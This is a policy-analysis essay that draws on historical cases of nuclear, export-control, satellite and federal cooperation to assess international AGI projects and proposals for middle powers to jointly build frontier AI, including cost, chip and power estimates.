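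In the version of the Multilateral Force that reached detailed planning, NATO members would jointly own 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles. Each ship would have a crew from several countries, so that no government could take it for itself. Launching a missile would require the consent of the United States and other main participants. Seven navies tested a mixed crew on an American destroyer in 1964 and 1965, and it worked reasonably well.

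The plan met political opposition. France refused to take part. Britain had become more dependent on the United States in 1962, when Washington cancelled the Skybolt missile that British bombers were due to carry and offered Polaris missiles instead. At Nassau that December, the two governments left unclear how separate the British force would be from the new allied one. *Anglo-American Nuclear Weapons Cooperation After the Nassau Conference* describes how British governments then tried to thwart the plan for mixed crews, to protect as much independence as they could. The Soviet Union objected that the force would bring West Germany closer to the bomb, and would not agree to a non-proliferation treaty while the plan survived. President Johnson stopped pressing for the force at the end of 1964.

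The plan also offered the allies little they didn't already have. Since the United States could veto a launch, they would have paid a large part of the cost of weapons they still couldn't use without permission. If Washington had given up the veto, the allies would have gained something real, but Congress would almost certainly have refused.

NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966. Defence ministers from a few members, including West Germany, began to meet regularly to discuss where to deploy nuclear weapons, what they were for and how allies would be consulted before their use. The ministers saw information that the Americans had kept to themselves. British and German officials largely drafted the guidelines that the ministers agreed in 1969 for the first use of nuclear weapons in a European war, though the American president could still ignore them.

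NATO's Nuclear Planning Group was a modest concession by the United States, which had to give up some secrecy and hold many meetings with its allies. The United States kept control of all its warheads and removed an obstacle to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which West Germany signed the following year. The group was one reason West Germany signed, and its dependence on American troops was another. The group still exists, and allies have chosen to stay in it.

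Britain tested Fable 5 in advance, but in June 2026 it had no regular seat with the American officials who decided to cut off foreign users. An AI version of the Nuclear Planning Group would have to provide one.

### CoCom and the limits of pressure

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in 1950. It kept lists of weapons, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Most NATO countries belonged to it, and Japan joined in 1952. It had a tiny staff and was not based on a treaty. Members had to agree unanimously on what went on the lists and on most exceptions, and each enforced the rules through its own customs and courts.

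Each member had a reason to cheat. If Germany refused to sell a machine tool to Moscow, everyone in the alliance was slightly safer, but a German company lost the whole sale.

The United States had two ways to press its allies to restrict strategic exports to the Soviet bloc. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end American aid to any country that shipped such goods there, but presidents repeatedly waived this penalty because cutting off an ally would have hurt the alliance more than the sale did. Control over American technology was the more lasting method. Foreign companies needed American permission to re-export American parts or designs, and they could lose their supply if they broke the rules.

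Allies could resist the United States. Britain led demands for shorter lists in 1954 and got them, and in 1957, without American consent, it dropped the stricter rules on trade with China. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies not to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour the contracts, and the administration lifted the order within five months.

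Michael Mastanduno, in *Economic Containment* (1992), argues that CoCom worked best when the United States kept the export-control lists fairly narrow and accepted the same restrictions as other members. It did not always do so, and by the 1970s American companies were getting more exceptions than those of any other member.

The most famous breach began in the early 1980s, when the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union several large computer-controlled milling machines. A Leningrad shipyard used them to shape submarine propellers. A smoother propeller makes less noise, so the submarine is harder to find. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. Toshiba Machine's export application described a much simpler machine that did not need CoCom approval.

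An employee of the trading company involved wrote to CoCom in 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial and dropped the matter until the United States produced more evidence. In 1987 Japanese police arrested two executives, and the chairman and president of Toshiba Machine's parent company resigned. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Congress later barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market for three years. Japan and Norway tightened their laws.

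The damage is hard to measure because Soviet submarines had started to get quieter before the machines arrived. An American spy ring had helped by telling Moscow how easily the US Navy could hear them. Norwegian police also found that companies in other CoCom countries had made similar sales. The committee learned of this sale only through a whistleblower, so it probably missed many others.

The threat of losing access to the American market had more effect than the Battle Act, perhaps because it penalized the company rather than the allied country. CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet collapse. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gives no member a veto over another's sales.

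### Intelsat

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat) is the clearest case of a leader sharing a technology it could have kept. In the early 1960s the United States had a large lead in communications satellites. COMSAT, a private company set up by Congress, raised $200 million from investors and had ordered its first satellite before any international agreement existed. European governments considered threatening to build a rival and concluded they couldn't.

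The United States still chose a joint system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, especially in developing countries, and did not want the telephone company AT&T to build a system that served only rich countries. It also needed other countries to set aside radio frequencies and to build ground stations or let Americans build them.

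The United States negotiated first with a small group of allies, who signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act. Members invested in proportion to their expected use and in return received satellite service, a share of the profits, free access to the inventions and technical data, and the right to own their ground stations. They could win contracts only if their price and quality were competitive.

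Voting shares also depended on use. Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1%. It says newcomers could take at most 17% of the votes, diluting the founders equally, which left the United States with at least 50.5%. These figures don't quite fit together, since 83% of 60.1% is 49.9%. The schedule to the 1964 agreement gives an initial share of 61%, which would leave 50.6%.

For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes in addition to its own. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. If a dispute over the budget, contracts or launches lasted more than 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5%, which those three countries could meet without Europe. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them permanently, and the United States could never make them alone.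 In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat's first satellite went up in 1965, and the system covered the world by 1969. The interim agreements also obliged the United States to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect in 1973. The permanent agreements capped the American vote at 40% however much the country used the system, took management away from COMSAT over six years and allowed separate regional systems. As other countries used the satellites more, the American share fell to about a quarter in the 1980s.

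So the United States kept its promise to give up power in Intelsat, although it had not kept its promise to Britain in 1946. The Intelsat promise was public and in writing, and Congress had passed a law asking for an international system. Breaking it would also have been expensive, because a satellite network is worth much less if other countries stop accepting its calls. The United States had also already made the choices it cared most about, such as the type of satellite.

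The United States kept control of its rockets and used it to protect Intelsat when France and West Germany needed a launch for Symphonie. Armed forces built separate military satellites, so Intelsat never had to share those. Competition from regional satellites and undersea cables eventually eroded Intelsat's advantage, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, proposes Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence. Belfield (2024) had earlier suggested a US-led partnership of allies and companies in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Forethought's proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is more detailed and includes a draft treaty, though Forethought warns that many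 of the specifics are surely wrong.

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. The project would hire one or more companies to build the system, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Countries that stayed out but stopped frontier training would get some shares and access to models, and those that kept training would lose all AI-related trade.

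The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other founders a combined 15%, and countries in good standing 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting its basic values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine.

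Companies get no votes, so if they bought the entire 23%, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, and could pass the two-thirds mark by itself. The second requirement, the consent of five other founders, would then be the only check, but the draft treaty at the end of the proposal omits it.

Forethought's proposal relies on hardware as well as votes. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, along with a switch that could shut down the data centres. This updates the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of spreading out the nuclear plants. These safeguards would help only if the Americans could not copy the model or disable the switches first, and nobody has yet built such a system for a project of this size.

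The comparison with Intelsat is weakest on timing. In 1964 the American lead in satellites was widely expected to shrink, so allies could accept poor terms for a few years. Forethought's proposed treaty is also temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045. But as Forethought acknowledges, AGI might make the American lead larger, and the United States would then have little reason to give up votes.

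Military use is another difficulty. Intelsat's members could share civilian satellites because their armed forces had separate ones, but the same AI model might write software, plan a campaign and find flaws in an enemy's networks. Forethought would address this by keeping the membership small. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* at the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that a multilateral project could stop the technology from spreading, and thought this alone might be reason to reject one. The cases of Fuchs in the British programme and Khan at Urenco's Dutch subcontractor support the worry, though Soviet spies also got into the purely American parts of the Manhattan Project.

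The United States would also have to get its companies to take part. In the 1960s it controlled the rockets and had paid for much of the satellite research, whereas private companies now own the AI models and most of the chips. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to improve the chances that China will join later, but Taiwan holds a chokepoint in chipmaking, so the project would depend on a supplier with no founding vote.

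Allies have more to bargain with now than in 1964. Forethought suggests that they form a group first and then, if necessary, threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, sell them to China or start a rival project. Those threats might win better terms, but they could also make the United States see its allies as competitors. In most of the race models, greater hostility makes the race more dangerous.

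### What the leader kept

The table applies the five conditions to these cases. It lists the Quebec Agreement separately from the 1958 agreement, and the Multilateral Force separately from the Nuclear Planning Group, because the results differed within each pair.

| Project | Staying beats leaving | Small group or main payer | Contributions hard to withdraw | Members can check each other | Leader tolerates it or cannot punish it | Result |
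|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement | Yes, until the war ended | Yes, the US | Only Britain's, since it had already shared its knowledge | Partly | No, Congress ended it | Built the bomb, then collapsed |
| 1958 agreement | Yes | Yes | Partly; needs US approvals | Mostly | Yes | Lasting, with gaps |
| Baruch Plan | No, for either side | Yes, two main powers | Disputed | Disputed | Only on its own terms | Never started |
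| Multilateral Force | No, for Britain and France | Yes, the US and West Germany | Never tested | Yes, mixed crews | At first | Abandoned |
| Nuclear Planning Group | Yes, except for France | Yes | No, the US owns its weapons | Partly | Yes | Still operating |
| CoCom | Mostly | Partly | No | Poorly | Yes, the US led it | Lasted 44 years, with leaks |
| Intelsat | Yes | Yes, the US | Yes, satellites and ground stations | Yes, votes followed use | Yes | Global service in five years |

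The fifth condition matters less here than it did for Airbus or Galileo because the dominant power belongs to every arrangement, and its own reasons for staying matter more. By 1945 the United States already had everything it needed from Britain under the Quebec Agreement except uranium. But it could not run a world satellite network without foreign ground stations, or keep machine tools from reaching the Soviet Union without Japanese customs officers.

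In the arrangements that lasted, the United States gave up information, some money and, in CoCom and Intelsat, the right to make certain decisions alone, but it kept the power to launch nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan was its only offer to hand over a decisive capability that nobody else had, and the handover would have been the plan's last step.

Most of what the United States received in return came from things its partners physically controlled, such as Congo uranium, British air bases and ground stations. For middle powers today, the nearest equivalents are Dutch lithography machines and the Korean and Japanese parts of the chip supply chain. These could lose value if the United States learns to make more of its own chips or already has enough. Britain got its worst terms after waiting, and Anderson's warning about a dwindling asset would apply to today's middle powers too.

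## When have states gone beyond alliance and merged?

Britain lost access to the atomic bomb project because it had already handed over its knowledge, and the United States gave up little by ending the exchange. States can guard against this by making sure any partner would lose a lot by leaving. Each gives a common body something it can't easily take back, such as tax revenue, control of an industry or command of an army. Political scientists call this *integration*, as distinct from an alliance, in which each government keeps the right to decide for itself.

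Integration can solve the commitment problem. Suppose two states each get 5 a year from a joint project and would get 4 alone. After a few years, one of them has learned enough to make 7 on its own, so it leaves. Its partner can foresee this and may refuse to start the project. Now suppose each state puts something worth 3 a year under joint control and loses it if it leaves. Leaving then brings 4 instead of 7, so both states stay.

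But a state that would once have got 4 alone would now get only 1. If its partner controls the common body, the partner can cut the state's share from 5 to just above 1, and the state will still be better off staying. So it matters a great deal whether one member is strong enough to take over the common body.

### The American states

The thirteen American states had something close to an alliance before they formed a union. Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone, and the states paid less than half of what it asked for. Congress tried to raise its own income through a 5% import duty, which needed every state's consent. Rhode Island refused in 1782, and New York in effect blocked a second version in 1786.

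In 1787 delegates in Philadelphia wrote a constitution that let a new national government tax people directly, raise an army and regulate trade. It would take effect once nine states ratified it, and would bind only the states that had done so. This rule kept any one state from blocking the others, and assured each state that it would not be joining a union of only three or four. New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify in June 1788. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, when it ratified by two votes after the US Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

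In the early United States, Virginia was the most populous state but had only about a fifth of the people, so it could not run the union alone. Small states also got the same number of votes in the Senate as large ones.

William Riker, in *Federalism: Origin, Operation, Significance* (1964), argued that federations begin as bargains about military or diplomatic threats. Some politicians want to extend their control but can't or won't use force. Others accept less independence because they want protection, or a share of what the larger state might conquer. Riker reported that these conditions held in every federation he examined.

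The Americans did face threats. Britain still held forts on American soil around the Great Lakes, Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American boats, and the national army had only about 700 men. But the threat had been much worse during the War of Independence, and even when British troops occupied New York, the states refused to let Congress tax. By 1787 the Americans also wanted a government that could repay war debts, open foreign markets and put down revolts like the one by indebted farmers in Massachusetts. Riker's conditions may be necessary for a federation, but almost any government can point to some threat or opportunity abroad, so they don't explain why the American federation formed when it did.

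The constitution also left open whether a state could leave. Eleven states tried to in 1860 and 1861, and the civil war that followed settled the question.

### Coal and steel

Jean Monnet, who ran French economic planning, worked on two plans for merging European states. In June 1940 he helped draft an offer of complete union between Britain and France, which Churchill made two days after German troops entered Paris. French ministers turned it down, and a new government asked for an armistice the next day.

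His second plan covered only two industries. In May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined them in signing a treaty in April 1951, and the common market in coal opened in February 1953. The High Authority in charge could fine companies and ban most subsidies. It could also tax coal and steel producers, so it didn't depend on governments for income. The treaty ran for fifty years and had no exit clause.

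Armies needed steel, so neither France nor Germany could easily rearm against the other without its partners noticing. Schuman declared that war between them would become "not merely unthinkable but materially impossible". French steelmakers also needed German coal, and West Germany wanted the Allies to lift their controls on its heavy industry.

Rosato (2010) argues in *Europe United* that France and West Germany agreed to share control because they were fairly evenly matched. Campbell (2014), in a hostile review of the book titled *Europe's Twentieth-Century Wars*, asks which year he has in mind. In 1950 West Germany was less than a year old, and the occupying powers still supervised much of its foreign policy. It had more industry than France but far less freedom to act, so the two were balanced only in the sense that each needed something from the other. The treaty that established shared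 control gave them an equal say, which would have been hard for France to get once Germany had recovered.

### The European army that France rejected

In September 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told NATO allies that West Germany had to help defend Europe. In a French poll the next month, 51% opposed German units even in a European army and 21% supported them. The poll appears in a 2012 exchange in the journal *International Security*, in which Krotz, Maher and colleagues debated Rosato's work.

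The French government proposed a joint army so that West Germany would not have one of its own. The six founding countries of the European Coal and Steel Community signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952. Soldiers from different countries would serve in mixed corps paid for from a common budget, and a nine-member commissariat would run the administration. The plan required more of France, which would have had to give up control of much of its army, than of West Germany, which had no army.

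Four of the six countries ratified the treaty, but the French Assembly rejected it in August 1954 by 319 votes to 264. Within two months, Western governments agreed to let West Germany raise its own army inside NATO, and Britain promised to keep four divisions on the continent. The six countries and Britain also formed the Western European Union, a looser alliance.

Rosato argues that NATO gave France the protection it needed, from a much stronger ally, while letting it keep control of its own forces. He thinks the French saw the Western European Union as a fallback that members could turn into a joint army if the Americans left.

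American protection weakened the case for a joint army in another way. Sheetz and Haine, two of Rosato's critics in the exchange, argue that a successful European army might have led the Americans to withdraw. President Eisenhower thought US troops could leave within four to eight years. France would then have faced the Soviet Union beside a rearmed Germany, without American help. Ripsman, another contributor, points out that French military leaders had thought German rearmament essential since 1948, but politicians delayed agreement until they had a firm American commitment.

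The United States supported the European army and threatened to reconsider its commitments in Europe if the project failed. A leader's protection can evidently undermine a merger that the leader wants. The French vote against the army also had other causes, including Stalin's death the year before, which had made the Soviet Union seem less dangerous, and opposition from both Communists and supporters of Charles de Gaulle.

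### Prussia pays its neighbours to join

From the start, Prussia was the dominant member of the Zollverein, the German customs union that began in 1834, and had more than half of its population. In 1818 Prussia had set up a single tariff around its territory, which surrounded several tiny states, and it taxed goods on the way to them. Some of these states had to accept the Prussian system because they had no other route to market.

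Prussia's larger neighbours tried to combine against it. Bavaria and Württemberg formed their own customs union in 1828, and Saxony, Hanover, Hesse-Kassel and others formed another with Austrian encouragement. Hesse-Kassel, which lay between Prussia's eastern and western lands, was short of money after unrest in 1830. In 1831 it left its partners and joined Prussia's customs union. Any coalition is vulnerable to side deals like this one, which ruined the union Hesse-Kassel had left.

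Prussia offered the other members of the customs union good terms. The members divided customs revenue by population, although Prussians bought more than their share of imports, so Prussia subsidised the others. They also spent less on border guards. Each member had a veto, and the treaties ran for fixed terms.

The veto became less useful as members came to rely on the customs union. When Prussia agreed a trade treaty with France in 1862, several southern states objected. Prussia said it would not renew the union unless they accepted the treaty. Many of them had no good alternative market, and by the end of 1864 they had all given in.

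The members of the Zollverein, a customs union, depended on Prussia economically, but most of the larger ones sided with Austria when Prussia went to war with it in 1866. The customs union largely kept working during the war. Prussia won, annexed Hanover and Hesse-Kassel among others, and replaced the members' vetoes with majority voting in which only Prussia kept a veto. The remaining southern states joined the Prussian-led German Empire in 1871, during a war against France. Political union thus followed two wars, although the states had not needed a military threat to form the customs union.

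### Athens turns its allies into subjects

The Delian League began in about 478 BC, after Greek cities had driven back a Persian invasion. Athens had the largest navy and took command. The members swore a permanent alliance, and each had one vote in its council. Some supplied ships, while others paid money into a treasury on the island of Delos.

The historian Thucydides thought the allies were partly to blame for Athens' growing control over them. Most of them preferred paying to serving at sea, so Athens built up its navy with their money while their own forces declined. When Naxos tried to leave in about 470 BC, Athens besieged it and forced it back in. Thasos rebelled a few years later in a dispute over a gold mine and trading posts, and Athens made it pull down its walls and surrender its ships.

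The Persian threat faded, but the payments continued. Athens moved the treasury to its own city in 454 BC and spent part of the money on itself. By 431 BC only Lesbos and Chios still had their own fleets.

Leaving the Delian League had come to carry heavy penalties, as a cure for the commitment problem requires, but only for the weaker members. Prussia's partners could at least keep their armies and count their share of the revenue. In both cases the smaller members would have been safer if they had kept the ability to do for themselves what the leader did for them. This is directly relevant to whether members of a joint AI project should contribute money or keep their own engineers and compute.

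### How much danger does a merger need?

Joseph Parent's *Uniting States* (2011) sets stricter conditions for union than Riker does. Parent calls voluntary unions "balancing coalitions of last resort" and argues that states give up independence only when an outside threat is "optimally intense, indefinite, and symmetrically shared". A mild threat doesn't justify the sacrifice, and states can meet a temporary one with an alliance. A state that is much safer than the others has less reason to join. The threat can also be too intense, as in France in 1940, when there was no time to build a union and some ministers thought surrender was better.

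Schwartz objects in *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union* that Parent left out the United Arab Republic, which Egypt and Syria formed in 1958. Syrian officers and politicians asked Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, for a union partly because they feared rivals at home, especially the Communists. Nasser insisted on a complete merger and the end of Syria's political parties. Egypt had more than four-fifths of the population and soon dominated the government. Syrian officers withdrew their country from the union after three and a half years. The case suggests that states can merge without Parent's conditions, but it is weak evidence that such mergers last.

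Rosato applies a similar argument to Europe. He distinguishes cooperation from integration and says states consider integration only when they face an exceptionally powerful adversary. Neither France nor West Germany could match the Soviet Union alone, and both feared the Americans would leave. Because military strength depends on industry, they began by combining their economies. Britain was safer behind the Channel and left integration to them.

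Krotz and colleagues ask why the smaller countries of North and Central America never merged against the United States, if a large imbalance of power is enough to make states unite. Presumably they mostly didn't fear an American invasion after 1945, or thought they could do nothing about one. In either case, power alone is a poor predictor of union. Walt found the same problem with the theory that states balance against power.

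### Soviet power or German factories?

In *Did Power Politics Cause European Integration?*, Moravcsik (2013) argues that economic interests mattered more than the Soviet threat. His best evidence concerns the European Economic Community, the common market that the six countries agreed to create in 1957. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, at first wanted more schemes for single industries, such as atomic power, under strong central institutions. In 1955, German business leaders threatened to withdraw their support and insisted on a customs union, and Adenauer gave way within hours.

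Moravcsik gives security some weight. In an earlier study of fifteen national negotiating positions, he found that geopolitics and related ideas had an important effect in seven and fundamentally changed the outcome in three. He thinks that without them West Germany would have preferred a free trade area, and Europe would have had weaker central institutions and no common farm policy. So even on his account, fear deepened integration, although trade did more to cause it. Jupille and Parsons (2022), in *Was Anybody Ever a Liberal Intergovernmentalist?*, summarise his general theory as resting on commercial advantage, bargaining power and the wish to make commitments between governments credible, which is the commitment problem again.

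His other main objection is that Europe created its single currency after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when Rosato's theory predicts less integration. Earlier, when the Soviet threat was high, the Defence Community failed, while the Coal and Steel Community, which mattered less to defence, succeeded.

Moravcsik also accuses Rosato of misreading sources. Rosato cited one document to show that German employers opposed a customs union, but it reported that they supported it. Moravcsik says he checked several dozen citations and found serious misrepresentation in nearly half. He chose citations that looked suspicious, so the rate for the whole book is probably lower, but many of them supported its central claims.

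Rosato published a reply in the same journal, *Security Studies*. He had also answered several of these points in the 2012 exchange with Krotz and colleagues. He argued there that a common market was itself a way to balance the Soviet Union, because large markets encourage the economies of scale and new technology on which military power depends. He said that plans for the currency dated from the 1980s, and that members carried them out because the 1990s were prosperous. In his view, members only cooperated on defence after 1991, since each state kept the right to decide.

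The first of these answers is partly persuasive, since the same tariff cut can serve trade and security. But it makes the theory hard to test, and it doesn't explain why German companies got their way against a chancellor who was thinking about the Soviet Union. The answer about the currency is weaker, because Rosato defines integration as giving a central body the right to make policy, and the countries that adopted the euro gave up their own monetary policy.

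His predictions have also done badly so far. In *A Bleak Future for the European Project*, a 2011 policy brief from International Security, he expected the European Union to muddle along at best and otherwise to keep fraying. Britain did leave in 2020, but that same year the remaining members agreed to jointly borrow up to €750 billion, well before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine brought back a serious military threat. Since the invasion they have spent much more on defence but have not created a joint army. That fits the explanation of 1954, because most of them still have NATO's protection.

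### What lasting unions had in common

| Union | Outside threat | Largest member | Time to set up | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American states | Moderate | Virginia, about a fifth of the people | Two years, 1787 to 1789 | Lasted, after a civil war |
| Coal and Steel Community | High | West Germany, about a third | Under three years, 1950 to 1953 | Grew into the European Union |
| Defence Community | High | West Germany, about a third | Nearly four years of talks | Never started |
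| Zollverein | Low | Prussia, more than half | Sixteen years, 1818 to 1834 | Absorbed into a Prussian-led empire |
| Delian League | High, then fading | Athens, by far the strongest at sea | About a year | Became an Athenian empire |
| United Arab Republic | Disputed | Egypt, more than four-fifths | A few weeks | Split after three and a half years |

The Coal and Steel Community and the Defence Community had the same members and the same enemy, so the level of threat can't explain why the first succeeded and the second failed. A common army required members to give up much more, and they could rely on NATO instead. States seem to pool their armed forces only when they face a danger that is serious, likely to last and shared fairly evenly, and even then they won't do it if a stronger country will protect them without requiring them to give up as much. Economic gain can be enough to persuade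 states to pool an industry or adopt a common tariff.

In the two unions that lasted without one member taking over, no member outweighed all the others combined. Members could still differ greatly in size. Virginia, for example, had more than twelve times as many people as Delaware. This pattern rests on too few cases to be called a rule.

The setup times are somewhat misleading. The American states had shared a Congress since 1774, and West Germany was under occupation when it joined the coal and steel talks. Europe didn't get a single currency until 46 years after the common market in coal opened.

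Today's middle powers are balanced well enough to merge, since none of Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Canada and South Korea outweighs the others combined, but they lack a serious enough common threat. The American cut-off of June 2026 lasted only eighteen days, and buying access to American models is still much cheaper than replacing them. If they merge anything soon, it will more likely be a single facility or budget than authority over AI as a whole.

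## Could a coalition build a frontier AI system of its own?

The most ambitious project middle powers could share, short of merging, is training a frontier model. Researchers have published several designs since 2024, and the most expensive would cost more than ten times as much as the next most expensive. The researchers disagree about how close to the frontier such a project has to get and whether it should copy the American developers or try something else.

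### Four designs

*CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) proposed a European laboratory modelled on the particle physics centre near Geneva. The laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years. Most of the money would buy and house 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units, each with two Blackwell chips, on at most five sites. About €4.5 billion would pay 3,000 staff.

The International Center for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, a follow-up from early 2025, proposes a governance structure for the laboratory. The first members would be the countries of the European Economic Area and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. A board of member governments would have the final say. Two boards of independent experts would advise it, one on whether the work keeps to the laboratory's mission and the other on scaling up and deploying systems. The laboratory would be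 a Joint Undertaking, the same legal form as EuroHPC, which runs the EU's shared supercomputers.

Tan and colleagues propose a company instead of a laboratory. They name ten countries, including Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Britain, that would each contribute an existing developer or national laboratory. The partners would train base models together and sell them under one brand, and each would then adapt the models to its own language and run them locally. As a first step, ten people from two laboratories would spend three months building a product on existing open models, using about $150,000 of computing time.

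Abecassis and colleagues do not specify the members or the total budget. Members would contribute money, compute, data or staff, and a few core sites would do most of the work. Governments would supervise the managers, who could act without seeking approval each time.

Leicht (2026) goes much further in *The Moonshot*, an essay he wrote days after the United States cut off Fable 5. His coalition would begin with the European Union, Canada and Australia, and would fund a private company that copies the leading American developers as closely as possible. Each government would appoint one person who understands the technology to deal with the company and otherwise leave it alone. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he put the cost at about $500 billion over four years.

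| Proposal | First members | Budget | Who runs it | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CERN for AI* | EU and close partners | €30–35 billion over three years | Laboratory under a board of governments | Trustworthy AI by new methods |
| Airbus for AI | Two laboratories, later ten or more countries | $150,000 of computing for a trial | Company owned by national partners | Products that sell, then frontier models |
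| Abecassis and colleagues | Not named | Tens of billions for infrastructure | Independent managers, government oversight | At or near the frontier |
| *The Moonshot* | EU, Canada, Australia | $500 billion over four years | Private-style company, one envoy per country | Match the frontier |

Leicht expects some readers to take his essay as a plan and others as an argument that the idea could never work. He is sceptical himself and told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't expect it to happen. But he thinks the conclusion follows from two premises, that the best models give their owners a decisive advantage and that allies can't rely on the United States to share them. Anyone who accepts both premises but still finds $500 billion absurd has to hope that one of them is wrong.

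### Money

Leicht's budget is $125 billion a year, or roughly half a percent of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia. These governments could afford it, since the EU alone agreed to borrow up to €750 billion in 2020. Getting approval is harder. Leicht doubts that any finance ministry would pay its share of a speculative project with no clear customers, and he recommends presenting it as something like a warplane purchase, which nobody expects to make a profit.

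The five big American cloud companies are expected to invest $700 billion or more in 2026, over five times Leicht's annual budget, and Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers can come close to matching that spending. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because much of the American spending goes on data centres that serve customers, and a coalition would need fewer of those at first.

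Abecassis and colleagues give much lower figures, projecting that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the cluster of chips for it $20.6 billion. These figures cover one run on one cluster, whereas a developer also pays for experiments, failed attempts and the next generation of models. The projections assume that past growth rates continue (2.4-fold a year for training runs and 1.9-fold for clusters). They may already be too low, since they put a 2026 run at $1.1 billion, while Anthropic's chief executive had expected $5–10 billion.

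Leicht calls his $500 billion budget an educated guess, and a rough check suggests it is high but plausible. *CERN for AI* estimates that 400,000 chips, with their networks and buildings, would cost €24.5 billion. At that rate, the roughly 3 million chips of the same generation that Leicht wants would cost about €184 billion, well under half of his budget. The rest would have to cover staff, electricity, newer chips as the first ones age, and whatever premium a latecomer pays.

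Joint projects also waste money. By the square-root rule from defence economics, three equal partners spending $500 billion would get what one country could buy for about $290 billion. Leicht proposes to avoid this by putting all the money into one company, but governments would find it hard not to interfere with it.

### Chips

This table compares public and proposed compute with what American companies have or expect to need. The chips are from different generations, so their counts are only roughly comparable.

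| | AI chips |
|---|---|
| Jupiter, Germany's new supercomputer | 24,000 |
| All EuroHPC machines in 2024 | 32,000, mostly older types |
| *CERN for AI* proposal | 400,000 |
| Seven planned EU data centres | 700,000 or more |
| Microsoft's reported target for the end of 2024 | 1,800,000 |
| Leicht's project | 3,000,000 |
| One 5-gigawatt data centre, filled with Blackwell chips | About 3,400,000 |
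| A US national project | About 12,000,000 |

The second-last row is included because Anthropic expects frontier training to need data centres of that size in 2028. Anthropic made the forecast while arguing for faster construction permits, so it had a reason to choose a high number. The last row converts an estimate from Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* that a US government project might gather hardware equivalent to 27 million H100s. A Blackwell chip does a little over twice the work of an H100.

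Existing public machines are far too small to train a frontier system, even if governments used them for nothing else. The planned EU data centres are a more serious option. Abecassis and colleagues expected five of them, with at least 100,000 chips each, by 2027, and the Commission's tender of July 2026 allows for seven. But the tender's roughly €30 billion in public and hoped-for private money would buy only about 490,000 Blackwell chips at the prices in *CERN for AI*. The chips would also be spread over several countries. Developers can train one model across distant sites, but somewhat less efficiently.

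A coalition can buy chips only if Nvidia has enough to sell and the US government allows the sale. Leicht points out that Nvidia would probably welcome another large customer because it depends on a handful of buyers. Washington has less reason to agree. It allows some chip sales to China partly because refusing encourages China to make its own, but Leicht notes that Europe would have none if refused. A government that had just withdrawn Fable 5 because of its cyber abilities would also be reluctant to equip foreigners to build their own version.

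### Electricity, staff and data

*CERN for AI*'s power estimates imply that 3 million Blackwell chips would need about 3.5 gigawatts, or 4.4 with cooling. Canada, Australia and Norway could host much of this capacity, but the main problem is connecting it to the grid. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled data centre finances and found that speed mattered more than energy prices or tax breaks. It estimated that a year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. At the same cost per megawatt, a year's delay to Leicht's project would cost over $20 billion, not counting the effect of falling further behind the leader. Unlike chips, permits and grid connections are at least under the members' control.

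Money can buy staff more easily. Paying 3,000 people an average of $2 million a year would cost $6 billion, about 5% of Leicht's annual budget. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or now work outside the United States and China, and suggest that a joint project could "call home" many of them. But the count includes researchers who grew up elsewhere and settled in California, and it doesn't measure how many would move back. Good researchers also want a lot of compute, so a project that couldn't get chips would have trouble hiring. Meta had plenty of compute and money, but Abecassis and colleagues think it still struggled because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers.

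Engineers at the leading developers now rely heavily on AI agents that write code, and Leicht says the best by far are American. If American companies or their government refused to supply them, the coalition's engineers would fall further behind every month. He suggests that the coalition buy access for as long as possible and train its own coding model before other models. Chinese open models could serve as a stopgap, but he thinks they would make the work harder.

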